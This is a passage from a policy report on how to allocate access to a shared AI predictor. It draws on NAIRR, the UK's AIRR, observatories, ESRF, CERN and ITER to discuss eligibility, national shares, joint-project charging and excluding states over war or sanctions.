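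According to Microsoft, one of the donors, applicants can come from universities, nonprofits and government agencies, or from start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Their project must involve AI, and they must share the results openly. They also need an email address from their institution, so the independent mathematician would again be ineligible.

At least two reviewers read each full proposal. They consider whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, has a feasible method, needs these resources and justifies the amount requested. They also consider the team's experience and whether it is ready to make progress soon. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to computers. It can reduce a request or move it to a different machine. Because company staff sit on this committee, applicants who want only government computers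 can ask to hide their proposals from the companies.

In 2024, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* stated that proposals submitted by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the month. By January 2026, Dahan was telling applicants to expect a decision within three months, followed by one to three weeks to set up access. The total wait could reach nearly four months, about as long as open models take to catch up with the best released closed models.

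Reviewers spend much of their effort on arithmetic. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) criticise a sample request for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each (the chips that do most AI computing). That comes to 72,000 GPU hours, but the experiments it describes took between 500 and 2,000. They rate as excellent another request, for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens to answer questions on a public data website for a year. However, at the prices given, the tokens would cost $1,375 a month, not the $1,335 stated. The request also allows only about 125 tokens a month, or less than 100 words, for each of the site's million users. Perhaps few of them would use the AI, but a short trial would predict usage better than a calculation, and the Start-Up route exists partly for such trials.

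### Who got access

The National AI Research Resource pilot supported 35 projects in its first round, in May 2024 (Department of Energy, *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, 2024). By September 2026, it had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

The number of people who missed out is harder to establish. NSF has described demand as "tremendous", but its *NAIRR at 2 years* gives the number of awards and not the number of applications, so an oversubscription ratio can't be calculated from it. In Canada's 2025 competition, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 projects and awarded 84% of the conventional computing they requested but only 31% of the GPU capacity, which implies ratios of requested to awarded capacity of about 1.2 and 3.2. The alliance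 had raised the minimum size of a request the year before, mainly to reduce the number of applications. Applications fell by 37, then rose by 32 the next year.

Reaching all 50 states is also a weak measure of fairness, since 851 of the 900 teams could be in one state and one in each of the others. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) report that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-active in the US, made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared computers from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. NSF's account has no comparable figure for the pilot, so it is unclear whether the pilot did better.

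NSF says that many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without NAIRR. This is believable, given a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. But NSF is judging its own programme and chose the success stories itself, and no independent evaluation seems to exist. A partial lottery, with lots drawn among borderline proposals, would have made one much easier, because NSF could now compare what the winners and losers went on to publish.

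### Relying on donors

The pilot depends heavily on companies. In 2025, UIDP, a network of universities and companies, reported that NSF had invested $30 million while industry contributed $80 million a year in computing and services. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged a million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Donors probably value their gifts at roughly list price, so their actual costs may be much lower.

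Donors can also stop giving. Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in September 2025, and Dahan did the same four months later. None of them gave a reason. The pilot could continue because one company's GPUs can often replace another's. If a predictor's only operator paused access, researchers would have no alternative.

For ordinary questions, the government of a rich country could avoid this risk by buying answers under a contract instead of depending on donations. At $650 of computing each, answering all 50,000 requests in the running example would cost $32.5 million a year. That is less than half of what companies were donating to NAIRR, and about 5% of the $655 million for AI in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The operator would still need enough chips and reviewers, and a few questions as hard as Navier–Stokes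 would use up the budget.

Public money isn't guaranteed either. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single portal, coordinate the providers and help users. According to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award can't pay for research or new infrastructure, so the computing has to come from elsewhere. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that NSF is also spending $100 million on regional centres, starting with ten.

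NAIRR still has no permanent status in law, although senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would give it one, according to the news site MeriTalk. The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's main budget by 54%, to about $4 billion, AIP reports. A House subcommittee recommended $7 billion instead, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). NAIRR therefore falls well short of assured access, meaning access backed by a commitment that no single government or company can easily revoke.

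### Choosing the subjects first

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (November 2025) invited proposals in materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies, and for AI systems that could make discoveries themselves. It advertised 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU hours, apparently as the sizes of individual awards. A million hours equals 114 GPUs running for a year, almost 30 times what the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use.

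Applicants had a month to respond. Independent experts judged whether each project fitted the priority areas, how ambitious it was, whether the team had used GPUs before and needed more to make progress, and whether the research was responsible. Asking for experience before granting a million GPU hours is sensible, but it favours people who already had access. NAIRR's Start-Up route lets newcomers gain that experience.

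Manual peer review may limit the UK's research computing services more than hardware does. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion after interviews with seven organisations involved in British research computing, including the ministry responsible for AIRR. Operators said an allocation review could take 60 to 100 hours of staff time, and some services take months to reach a decision. The paper's survey of ten people, mostly computing staff and funders, found no agreement on what a fair allocation would be.

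Zachariadis and colleagues also tested how much the rules matter by simulating different orders for real jobs recorded on Anvil, an American university computer that is now part of the NAIRR pilot. The machine was only about a quarter full, so every rule gave nearly the same result. When they simulated a much busier machine, the average wait was 113 minutes under first come, first served and 81 minutes when priority depended on a job's size. Demand may have grown since the jobs were recorded in 2022 and 2023, but an operator should check that capacity is short before designing elaborate rules to ration it.

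The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, also starts from national priorities. In March 2026, the department offered $293 million for AI-for-science projects, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer worry that calls like this favour institutions that already have partnerships and enough administrative staff to respond quickly. The priorities also affect how much money is left for other researchers. In July 2026, the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, while overall federal science funding was set to fall the next year (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

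Choosing subjects first is quick, and it lets elected governments decide what public money is for. But a predictor might be most valuable for questions that no ministry thought to list. An operator could reserve 2,000 of its 10,000 slots for the government's priorities and leave the rest open to every field.

### OpenAI's proposal

In *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*, OpenAI's letter to the White House's science office, Park (2025) proposes a National Frontier AI Access Allocation that would let researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits use finished models. Access would be easy to obtain, and researchers could explore freely as well as work on defined projects. Park compares AI use to telescope time and supercomputing hours, and argues that scientists can't develop new ways of working with AI unless they can use it heavily for a long time.

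This proposal is the closest of these programmes to rationing a predictor, but the letter doesn't specify a budget, a number of tokens, or how the government would choose between applicants if too many applied. "Lightweight" access would suit everyday questions, but somebody would still have to decide who gets 10,000 agents for four days.

OpenAI also has a financial interest in the idea, since the government would presumably pay companies like OpenAI for the access, but that doesn't make it a bad idea. A programme that bought from several companies, and let researchers choose between them, would reduce the conflict of interest and the damage if one company withdrew. OpenAI has since given academics free seats itself, but it can change or end that offer at any time.

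### Computing time and finished answers

A researcher who wins computing time still needs a model, data and the skill to run them, whereas a predictor would give her a finished answer. NAIRR and AIRR assess a team's technical experience because an inexperienced team could waste thousands of GPU hours on a program that doesn't work. A predictor's operator could mostly drop this assessment, which would help small colleges that have good scientists but no computing staff.

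A big advantage of computing time is that researchers can use it to study AI itself. NSF says one NAIRR project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, will let researchers examine how large language models process information internally. Scientists who received only answers couldn't do this, and they would have to trust the operator about how reliable the predictor was. A government that buys answers should therefore keep funding computing time, so that independent researchers can check the answers.

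Researchers also reveal more of their ideas by asking a predictor questions than by applying to NAIRR. NAIRR can hide a proposal from companies by using government machines, but a predictor's operator has to process every question. At best, the operator could keep the questions away from its own research staff and let outsiders audit whether it does.

Several of NAIRR's practices would work just as well for allocating answers. Small requests should have a quick route, and large ones should start with a trial. When capacity is short, reducing a request is often better than rejecting it, though this doesn't work for requests such as proofs, where a small part of the answer isn't useful.

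Taking back unused capacity would also help. Zachariadis and colleagues report that DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, cancels unused credits every three months. It also investigates when small projects use less than 50% of their allocation or large ones less than 80%. If the predictor's 500 projects used only 80% of their 20 slots each, 2,000 slots would go to waste unless the operator reclaimed them. The operator should let projects return slots early without hurting their chances in the next round, so that teams are less tempted to use leftover slots on trivial questions.

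### Colleagues in other countries

Everyone who uses a NAIRR grant must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States, which rules out an American professor at a university in Nairobi. Only a few of the resources require American citizenship, so a Kenyan postdoc at a university in Texas can take part. ACCESS, NSF's general programme for research computing, usually requires only the project's leader to be based in the United States.

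A rule that admitted citizens or residents would let in the American professor but exclude the Kenyans in her laboratory. Admitting only citizens would be worse for research, because it would also exclude the postdoc in Texas. If four of the ten people in an American laboratory were foreign nationals, a citizens-only rule would force them to ask the other six to submit their questions to the predictor for them.

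International teams have trouble even with a rule based on location. Suppose a team has members in Austin and Bristol. The Austin members could apply to NAIRR, and the Bristol members could apply to AIRR if their subject was on the British list, but one application might succeed and the other fail. The UK also requires applicants to stay in the country for the whole project, so a researcher who moved to Paris for a job halfway through would no longer meet the requirement.

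These rules are much easier to get around when the grant consists of answers rather than computing time. Running their British colleagues' programs can take the members in Austin days of work, but with a predictor they could paste in a colleague's question and email back the answer. A residence rule would therefore do little to keep answers inside the country, especially if the programme required researchers to publish them. It would also hide who was asking, which matters if the question is dangerous. Unless the law forbids it, an operator would do better to let the Austin team list its foreign members, vet them like everyone else, and count their questions against the team's budget.

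## Dividing capacity among member states

When several countries pay for a predictor together, they have to agree on how many slots each country's researchers get. Under national shares, a state that pays 30% of the cost gets 30% of the slots, and its researchers compete mainly with each other. Under open merit access, reviewers rank all applicants on one list, regardless of country. Observatories and synchrotrons use both rules, and several mix them.

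### Open skies, minimums and regional shares

The National Radio Astronomy Observatory, which runs the Very Large Array in New Mexico, comes closest to open merit access. It accepts proposals from "anyone anywhere", a policy known as open skies, even though the United States pays for the telescopes.

The Hubble telescope is also open to everybody, but European astronomers are guaranteed at least 15% of its time in return for hardware and staff from the European Space Agency (ESA). They usually win more. Their share has been closer to 25% in some years, according to ESA's *Europe & Hubble*, and ESA reports that European-led teams won a record 36% of the orbits in 2016. STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) gives a figure of 19.4% for 2025.

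The Webb telescope has minimum shares of observing time of 15% for ESA's member states and 5% for Canada, averaged over the life of the project. Under STScI's *JWST Proposal Submission Policies*, reviewers ignore nationality, and the normal selection has been enough to meet both minimums. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that Europe won 26.5% of the hours in the fifth year and Canada won 5.6%. A minimum doesn't reduce scientific quality as long as the partner would have won that much time anyway, and it reassures the government that is paying. Canada is much closer to its minimum than Europe is, so a run of bad years could force STScI to choose between meeting Canada's minimum and following the reviewers' ranking.

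ALMA, the group of radio telescopes in Chile, comes much closer to dividing time purely by national share. Chile gets 10% of the time as host, East Asia 22.5%, and Europe and North America 33.75% each, according to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *ALMA Cycle 12 Proposal Review* (2025). Every region gives up a proportional part of its time to researchers from the rest of the world. Because the observatory balances time between regions, a proposal can lose to one that reviewers ranked lower. For the year that began in October 2026, European astronomers requested 10.2 hours for every hour available to them, and Chileans 5.2, according to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026). A Chilean astronomer therefore has roughly twice a European's chance of getting time.

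### Correcting the balance at a synchrotron

The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble first allocates capacity by merit, then adjusts the result. Its largest funders are France (27.5%), Germany (24%), Italy (13.2%) and the UK (10.5%), according to ESRF's *Members and associates*.

In the first decade of the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), Germany and Italy tended to get less beam time than they paid for, while the UK, Spain and the Nordic countries got more. According to NordForsk, which funds Nordic research cooperation, ESRF's council responded in 2004 by deciding to allocate 80% of beam time on reviewers' grades alone. For the other 20%, ESRF would combine the grades with a formula that favoured countries using less than their share. ESRF's *Proposal Review* still lists country balance as an additional criterion.

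Members also had to pay extra if their use exceeded their share by more than an eighth. The Nordic countries together paid 4% of the budget, so their limit was 4.5%. In 2009 they used 5.9%, almost 50% more than their share, but the extra charge of €541,000 raised their bill by only about 16%. Spain chose not to pay for its overuse, and ESRF limited its use to 4%.

An overuse fee lets good research continue when a country reaches its limit, but the government must then pay extra because its scientists wrote excellent proposals. A fee well below the full cost, like the Nordic one, seems a reasonable compromise.

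Among themselves, the Nordic countries adjust their payments to match their use. Since 2008, each country's share of the joint bill has depended on how much beam time its scientists used over three earlier years. Norway's share rose from 14% to 25.6%, while Denmark's fell from 28.5% to 19.9%. This lets reviewers judge proposals on scientific merit, but finance ministries can't know their future bills. Four friendly neighbours dividing about €4 million a year can accept that uncertainty, but rival governments paying for a predictor might not.

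### Splitting the 10,000 slots

Suppose three states pay for the predictor. State A pays 50% of the cost, State B 30% and State C 20%. A fourth state hosts the computers and gets 10% of the slots, or 1,000. Another 15%, or 1,500, go into an open pool for which researchers from any country can compete. The remaining 7,500 go to the three paying states:

- State A: 50% × 7,500 = 3,750
- State B: 30% × 7,500 = 2,250
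- State C: 20% × 7,500 = 1,500

If the predictor costs $10 million a year, as in the earlier pricing example, the three states pay about $1,333 for each slot they get, instead of $1,000. The difference pays for the host's slots and the open pool.

The operator then needs a rule for states that run out of good requests. Suppose reviewers consider 20,000 of the 50,000 requests good enough to deserve a slot. The operator could proceed as follows:

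1. It goes down each state's own list and accepts good requests until the state's reserved slots run out.
2. State C has only 1,100 good requests and the host has only 900, so they leave 500 slots unused. The operator adds these to the open pool, which grows to 2,000.
3. It gives the open pool to the best requests still waiting, wherever they come from.

If 1,200 of the slots in the open pool go to State B and 800 to other countries, the result is:

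| Researchers from | Reserved slots | Good requests | Slots won | Slots on merit alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State A | 3,750 | 7,000 | 3,750 | 3,600 |
| State B | 2,250 | 8,000 | 3,450 | 4,200 |
| State C | 1,500 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 400 |
| Host | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 300 |
| Other countries | 0 | 3,000 | 800 | 1,500 |

The shares give 1,450 slots to requests outside the best 10,000. State B and the countries that paid nothing lose those slots, and State C and the host gain most of them. Without a minimum standard, the operator would also have to accept 500 requests that reviewers considered too weak.

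The operator should fill the open pool last. If it filled the pool first, State A would get part of it for its best requests and still fill all 3,750 reserved slots with its next-best ones.

Under ESRF's mixture, the operator would give 8,000 slots to the highest-ranked requests and could direct only the other 2,000 to particular states, so at most 2,000 of the best 10,000 requests would lose their slots. Guaranteed minimums could displace even fewer. If each state's minimum were half its reserved slots, State C would need 350 slots beyond those it won on merit and the host would need 200, so only 550 of the best requests would be displaced. But State C might refuse to pay $2 million for 750 answers.

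The member states also need a rule for unused slots, such as State C's 400. If State C could save them indefinitely, it might one day demand thousands at once, but if they expired every December, its researchers would rush to submit questions they didn't much care about. Averaging use over three years, as the Nordic countries do for their payments, would limit both problems.

### The scientific cost of shares

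Shares probably reduce the quality of the science, because they sometimes replace a better proposal with a worse one. The effect is smaller when the shares closely match where good proposals come from. At ALMA they match fairly well. In the year that began in October 2025, Europeans requested 37% of the hours on the main array and got 33% of the high-priority time, while Chileans requested 8% and got 11%. Only about 6% of the time went to a different region than it would have if ALMA had divided it in proportion to requests.

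Reviewers rate proposals from some regions higher than those from others. *Current Metrics of EA Proposals* (Hatsukade, 2026) reports that North American proposals rank above average, while those from Chile and from outside the member regions tend to rank below it. European proposals ranked above East Asian ones in the first ten rounds, but the gap has been shrinking since about the ninth. This may be because guaranteed time helped East Asian astronomers gain experience, but ALMA also switched to distributed review at about that time, which changed who the reviewers were.

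ESRF believes that its 2004 correction did no significant harm, because peer review is too uncertain to separate proposals near the cut-off. ESRF was judging its own policy, but its argument fits Patat's finding that reviewers often disagree. Swapping 1,450 of the predictor's winning requests because of nationality would change far fewer results than a second review would, though each swap would replace a higher-ranked request with a lower-ranked one.

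Data on scientific output don't settle whether regional shares or open access works better. According to IRAM's *Science user portal* (2026), ALMA had the highest impact factor of any major astronomical facility in 2024, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent work. Excellent science is therefore possible under regional shares, but ALMA can make observations that other telescopes can't, and it might have done even better under open access.

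Comparisons between countries are no more reliable. Brown, Seth and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact evaluation of ESRF* that the UK pays 10.5% of ESRF's budget, made about 9% of visits between 2011 and 2018, and contributed to 17% of the publications. The 17% probably overstates the UK's return, because 92% of the British papers in 2021 had a foreign partner, and a paper by British and French scientists presumably counts for both countries. The countries' percentages would then add up to far more than 100%.

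### Why a government would keep paying

The best argument for national shares is that they give governments a reason to pay. Open merit access tempts governments to free ride, which means benefiting from the predictor without helping to pay for it. Suppose State C stopped paying its $2 million under open access. The operator could then afford only 8,000 slots, and State C's researchers, who win 4% of slots on merit, would get 320 instead of 400. Their government would save $25,000 for every answer they lost. Under national shares, State C would lose its reserved slots and could compete only for the open pool.

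Even with shares, governments can cut their payments. In 2010, Italy and the UK had trouble funding science, and the ESRF's council let them reduce their contributions for up to three years. ESRF (2010) announced that Italy would pay 13% of the approved budget instead of 15%, and the UK 10% instead of 14%. Both kept their votes, but ESRF limited their scientists to 13.41% and 10.32% of beam time. Since British scientists had usually used more than their country's share, they probably lost over a quarter of their time. The facility had 6% less to spend and planned to run fewer beamlines or shorter hours.

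Under the cap, British scientists got less access because their government paid less, which is how shares are supposed to work. The cap also kept the other members from subsidising the two countries' researchers. But the cut outlasted the emergency. Italy now pays 13.2% and the UK 10.5%, close to the "temporary" rates. An operator should expect some members to reduce their payments eventually, and should avoid signing ten-year chip contracts that depend on every member maintaining its payments.

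Besides improving science, open access needs less bookkeeping and can encourage other countries to open their own facilities in return. Reciprocity isn't guaranteed, though. Under ESRF's *Users from Non-Contracting Party Countries*, a team from outside the membership needs either a partner from a member country or a proposal of exceptional scientific or technical value. The United States can offer open access to its telescopes because it wants them for its own astronomers anyway. A government willing to pay for a whole predictor could make the same choice. But when three governments each hope that the other two will pay, the operator needs to give each a share of the capacity, or at least a guaranteed minimum.

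Paying members can still choose open competition. At ELI ERIC, a European laser facility funded by its member states, international panels rank proposals. The facility also has a "mission-based" route, in which strategic considerations such as innovation and social needs can count. If a predictor had a few rich and generous members, they could adopt the same approach, but this would be risky if most members had to justify the cost to their parliaments every year.

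### Money, chips, electricity, data and staff

Contributions to large facilities often come as equipment. For Hubble, ESA supplied a camera, the solar arrays and 15 staff, according to Benvenuti (*HST*). For Webb, ESA lists one instrument, the optics for another, a rocket launch and operations staff. In 1996, ESA agreed to provide a mechanism for driving Hubble's solar arrays in return for 15% of observing time, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1996). That share looks more like the result of negotiation between the two agencies than a calculation of what the equipment was worth.

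A predictor's member states would have to bargain over chips, electricity, data and staff as well as money. The fairest general rule is probably to credit each contribution at the price the operator would otherwise have paid for it that year.

Chips lose value quickly. Suppose State C provides chips that would cost $2 million a year to rent, while the other states pay $8 million in cash. A year later, newer chips have cut the rental value to $1.2 million. State C's contribution has fallen from 20% of the total to 13%, even though it still provides the same chips. The operator should revalue chips every year. Otherwise, a state could claim a fifth of the slots for obsolete hardware.

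Electricity is much easier to value than data. The operator uses electricity every month and can compare its price with other offers, but nobody knows in advance how much a country's medical records will improve the answers. The country also can't easily withdraw its records after training. In return, it might accept a fixed number of slots for several years, with more if tests showed that the data helped.

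Staff lent by a member state can be worth more than their salaries, because trusted reviewers of dangerous questions are hard to find. Lending three experienced virologists could relieve that shortage sooner than sending the money to hire them.

The ESRF avoids some of these valuations. Groups of researchers built and run 13 of its 44 beamlines, and can give their members priority on them. In return, they reserve a third of the time for applicants who come through the ordinary review. Similarly, a state could supply chips to the operator, keep two-thirds of the answers the chips produce and give the rest to the open pool. If the chips became obsolete, the state's allocation would shrink automatically.

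The host's 10% also needs a justification. Chile has unusually good sites for telescopes, whereas many countries could host a data centre. A host therefore has little bargaining power before construction, but gains much more once the chips are in a building that depends on its courts and power grid. The members should agree on the host's share before construction begins.

### Charging joint projects

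A project with researchers in several countries has to count against some country's share. The simplest method is to count it against the leader's country, but teams can easily exploit this. In the example, State A has 7,000 good requests for 3,750 reserved slots, so a good request has about a 54% chance of getting a slot before the open pool is considered. State C has slots for all its good requests, so a team with members in both states could guarantee a good request a slot by naming its member in State C as leader.

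Splitting the charge reduces this advantage. The Nordic countries divide the beam time of a joint project by institution when they work out their bills:

charge to a country = slots used × (its institutions on the team / all member-country institutions on the team)

If a 20-slot project has two laboratories in State A, one in State B and one in a non-member country, State A is charged 13.3 slots and State B 6.7, because the non-member laboratory doesn't count. A team could still add a laboratory in State C that does no work, but that would move only a quarter of the charge to State C.

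Limiting a country's share can also make its scientists less welcome as partners. NordForsk reports that users feared this when ESRF capped British and Italian beam time. If a British scientist's part of a joint project would exceed her country's remaining allocation, a French team has a reason to choose another partner, even if she is the better scientist. Counting her part against the open pool when her country's slots run out would remove that reason.

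The operator could also wait until the end of the year and charge each slot to the country of the person who used it. Its records would already show who asked each question, though colleagues could still ask questions on one another's behalf.

Members will want to check these accounts. ESRF gives national delegates each proposal's title, the names and affiliations of its proposers, and the beam time they requested and received. The delegates agree in writing not to pass this information on for uses that could harm the researchers. With a predictor, even the title of a proposal could reveal a valuable idea to a rival government. The operator should tell delegates only how many slots each institution used, and let an independent auditor check the rest.

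## Excluding states because of war or sanctions

A member state may go to war while its researchers still have unused slots. The other members must then decide whether to keep answering those researchers' questions, and they may have no right to stop under the agreement they all signed. European laboratories faced a similar decision when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Their responses depended largely on Russia's legal position in each laboratory.

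### CERN and the institute at Dubna

CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, could exclude Russia fairly easily because Russia was an observer, not a member. Russian scientists took part under a five-year agreement. On 8 March 2022, the CERN Council, which represents the member states, suspended Russia's observer status. The resolution needed the votes of two-thirds of all members (CERN, 2022). Existing work continued, but later that month the Council also stopped offering contracts of association to new people from Russian and Belarusian institutions, according to the European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022).

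In December 2023, the CERN Council decided to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. The agreements would have renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice (CERN, 2023). Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024, 33 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The ban depends on a scientist's employer, so a Russian physicist at a German university could stay, but one at a Moscow university had to leave. CERN expected it to affect about 500 people linked to Russian institutes, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). The Independent reported that in 2022 nearly 7% of CERN's roughly 18,000 researchers, or more than 1,000 people, had such links. Some had presumably left or changed employers by 2024, though the two counts may also define the group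 differently.

CERN lost Russia's contributions of money and expertise, as Research Professional News pointed out. Russian institutes had already lost some of the credit for their work. In spring 2023, the teams running CERN's experiments decided to leave the institutes' names out of their author lists, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

The Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, which is in Russia but had 19 member countries in 2022. It suspended the institute's observer status and ruled out new collaborations, but kept CERN's agreement with the institute. Those restrictions remain in place and the institute still takes part in CERN's work, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. A physicist employed at Dubna can therefore work at CERN even though a colleague from Moscow can't.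 This preserves some contact, but it is a strange result if the aim is to deny Russia the benefits of CERN.

### When the excluded state is a shareholder

Russia was a shareholder in the European Synchrotron (ESRF), and the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre, represented it on the council. Russia declined to attend the council's extraordinary meeting on 22 March 2022, and every other member condemned the invasion of Ukraine (ESRF, 2022). According to ESRFnews' *ESRF Council condemns aggression against Ukraine* (2022), the council suspended new collaborations with Russian institutes and stopped inviting Russian organisations to join advisory bodies. These steps did not take away Russia's shares.

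Individual scientists lost access sooner. One Russian team had beam time booked for April 2022. On 4 March, ESRF (2022) emailed the team to say that it had suspended visits from Russian laboratories because the EU had closed its airspace to Russian flights. Staff offered to look into running the experiment remotely or moving it to later in the year.

Russia was also a shareholder in European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg. By late 2024, Russian scientists had lost access to that too, according to T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons*.

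The experience of FAIR, an accelerator centre in Darmstadt, suggests why laboratories restrict a shareholder's scientists instead of removing the shareholder. Russia's shares in FAIR belong to Rosatom, the state nuclear company. FAIR says independent lawyers found no basis in international or company law for excluding Rosatom. Russia therefore kept its shares, but FAIR was able to cancel its contracts with the Russian organisations that were making parts for it.

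A predictor's founding agreement should specify whether a suspended member keeps its vote and who replaces its money. In the earlier example, State C pays a fifth of the cost, so if the members suspended it, the operator could afford only 8,000 slots. The other members had been getting 8,900, so they would have to give up 900 answers a year or raise their payments by $900,000, about 11%.

### A German telescope on a Russian satellite

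The eROSITA telescope was mapping the whole sky in X-rays from a Russian satellite when Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany's Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics had built the telescope and operated it, and the German and Russian space agencies jointly funded the mission, according to *Germany switches off black hole telescope on Russian satellite, halts space cooperation*. Two days after the invasion, the institute put eROSITA into safe mode, following a recommendation to freeze cooperation with Russia. It didn't need Russia's consent because it controlled the instrument.

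The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics' *Statement on the status of the eROSITA instrument aboard Spektr-RG (SRG)* (2022) reported that the eROSITA telescope had finished four of its eight planned sky surveys. German scientists could still analyse the data they had, but the shutdown stopped them from collecting more. DW's *Russia plans to restart German telescope unilaterally* (2022) reported that the head of Russia's space agency said in June 2022 that the agency would restart the telescope alone, and that an expert warned this might damage it. The telescope was still in safe mode that November, when the institute began a technical check.

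Germany gave up half of its own survey to stop working with Russia. A predictor's operator, by contrast, could cut off one country's accounts and keep serving everyone else, unless the computers were in that country. If they were, the government there could seize them or switch off their power.

### Why Russia is still in ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that Euratom (the EU's nuclear body), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. Russia has a 9.1% share. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that, according to the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, a member can leave only by its own choice. Russia could block an amendment to change this, because the founding agreement requires ITER's council to be unanimous before it recommends one (European Commission, *Commission Decision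 of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement*, 2006).

ITER also needs Russian parts, including equipment that protects the reactor's superconducting magnets. When a 200-tonne Russian magnet coil left St Petersburg for France, Research Professional News described the project as technically exempt from sanctions. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, a question to the European Commission, Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a member of the European Parliament, called Russia's role deeply problematic but accepted that ending it would endanger the whole project. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quotes the head of Russia's ITER centre as saying that a country that left the project would still have to supply everything it had promised.

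ITER and Russia have grown closer in 2026. On 4 June, ITER's director-general signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in St Petersburg on joint research and training (ITER, 2026). Six weeks later, Russia's science minister toured the site and called ITER "a unique space of trust". The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* lists Russia's continued participation as a significant concern and asks for strict enforcement of sanctions when ITER buys components.

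To be able to expel an aggressor, the members of a shared predictor would need an expulsion clause, which ITER lacks, and they would have to avoid relying on one country for parts that nobody else can make. But then they could not promise every state that it won't be expelled, as ITER does. That promise is close to assured access, so it would strongly attract a state choosing between joining and building its own system.

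### Nationality, residence, employer or owner

Suppose an operator decides to exclude Russia. Whether a particular researcher loses access depends on which tie to Russia counts:

| Applicant | Nationality | Residence | Employer's location | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen at a university in Munich | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| German citizen living in Moscow and teaching at a state university there | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
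| Russian citizen in Moscow working remotely for a Swiss university | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| Kazakh citizen in Almaty at a local company that a Russian state firm mostly owns | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |

Governments can combine these tests. A sanctions regulation from the European Union (2023) bars companies from providing gas storage to Russian citizens, residents of Russia and organisations established there. It also covers organisations in which any of these owns more than 50%, and anyone acting on their behalf. That makes sense for gas storage, where the EU wants to keep Russia away from an essential supply. In science, the same rule would exclude a Russian who had left the country because she opposed the war.

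AI companies have mostly decided whom to exclude by location and ownership. Anthropic already barred customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but companies from restricted regions kept gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In September 2025, it therefore banned any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also worried about distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

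CERN's Council needed a formal vote of its member states to make the final break with Russia, and it gave Russian scientists almost a year's notice. Anthropic could make its change by rewriting its terms of service. An ownership rule doesn't exclude individuals by nationality, so it would allow a Chinese chemist at a French university. The American cut-off of June 2026, by contrast, applied to foreign users in general.

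A 50% threshold is easy to check but easy to avoid. A Chinese group that owns 45% of a company may control it completely if every other shareholder has a tiny stake. The EU's wording deals with this better because it also covers anyone who acts at an excluded organisation's direction, though an operator would struggle to prove that someone was doing so.

The best starting point for a predictor is probably to exclude organisations in the aggressor state and those the state controls abroad, and to admit its citizens who work elsewhere. Some answers would still reach Moscow by email, but a nationality rule wouldn't prevent that either.

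### Ending existing work and letting a state return

CERN blocked new people about a month after the invasion but let existing work with Russia continue for more than two and a half years, which gave doctoral students time to finish or move. If projects last a year, a predictor's operator could end an excluded state's access within 12 months by refusing new ones. The operator should stop projects with obvious military uses immediately, but could let a malaria team, for example, use its last eight slots.

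The laboratories said much less about how Russia could return. CERN's then director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, spoke of "leaving the door ajar" if conditions allowed, and ESRF promised to monitor the situation. Neither laboratory specified in these statements what would have to change.

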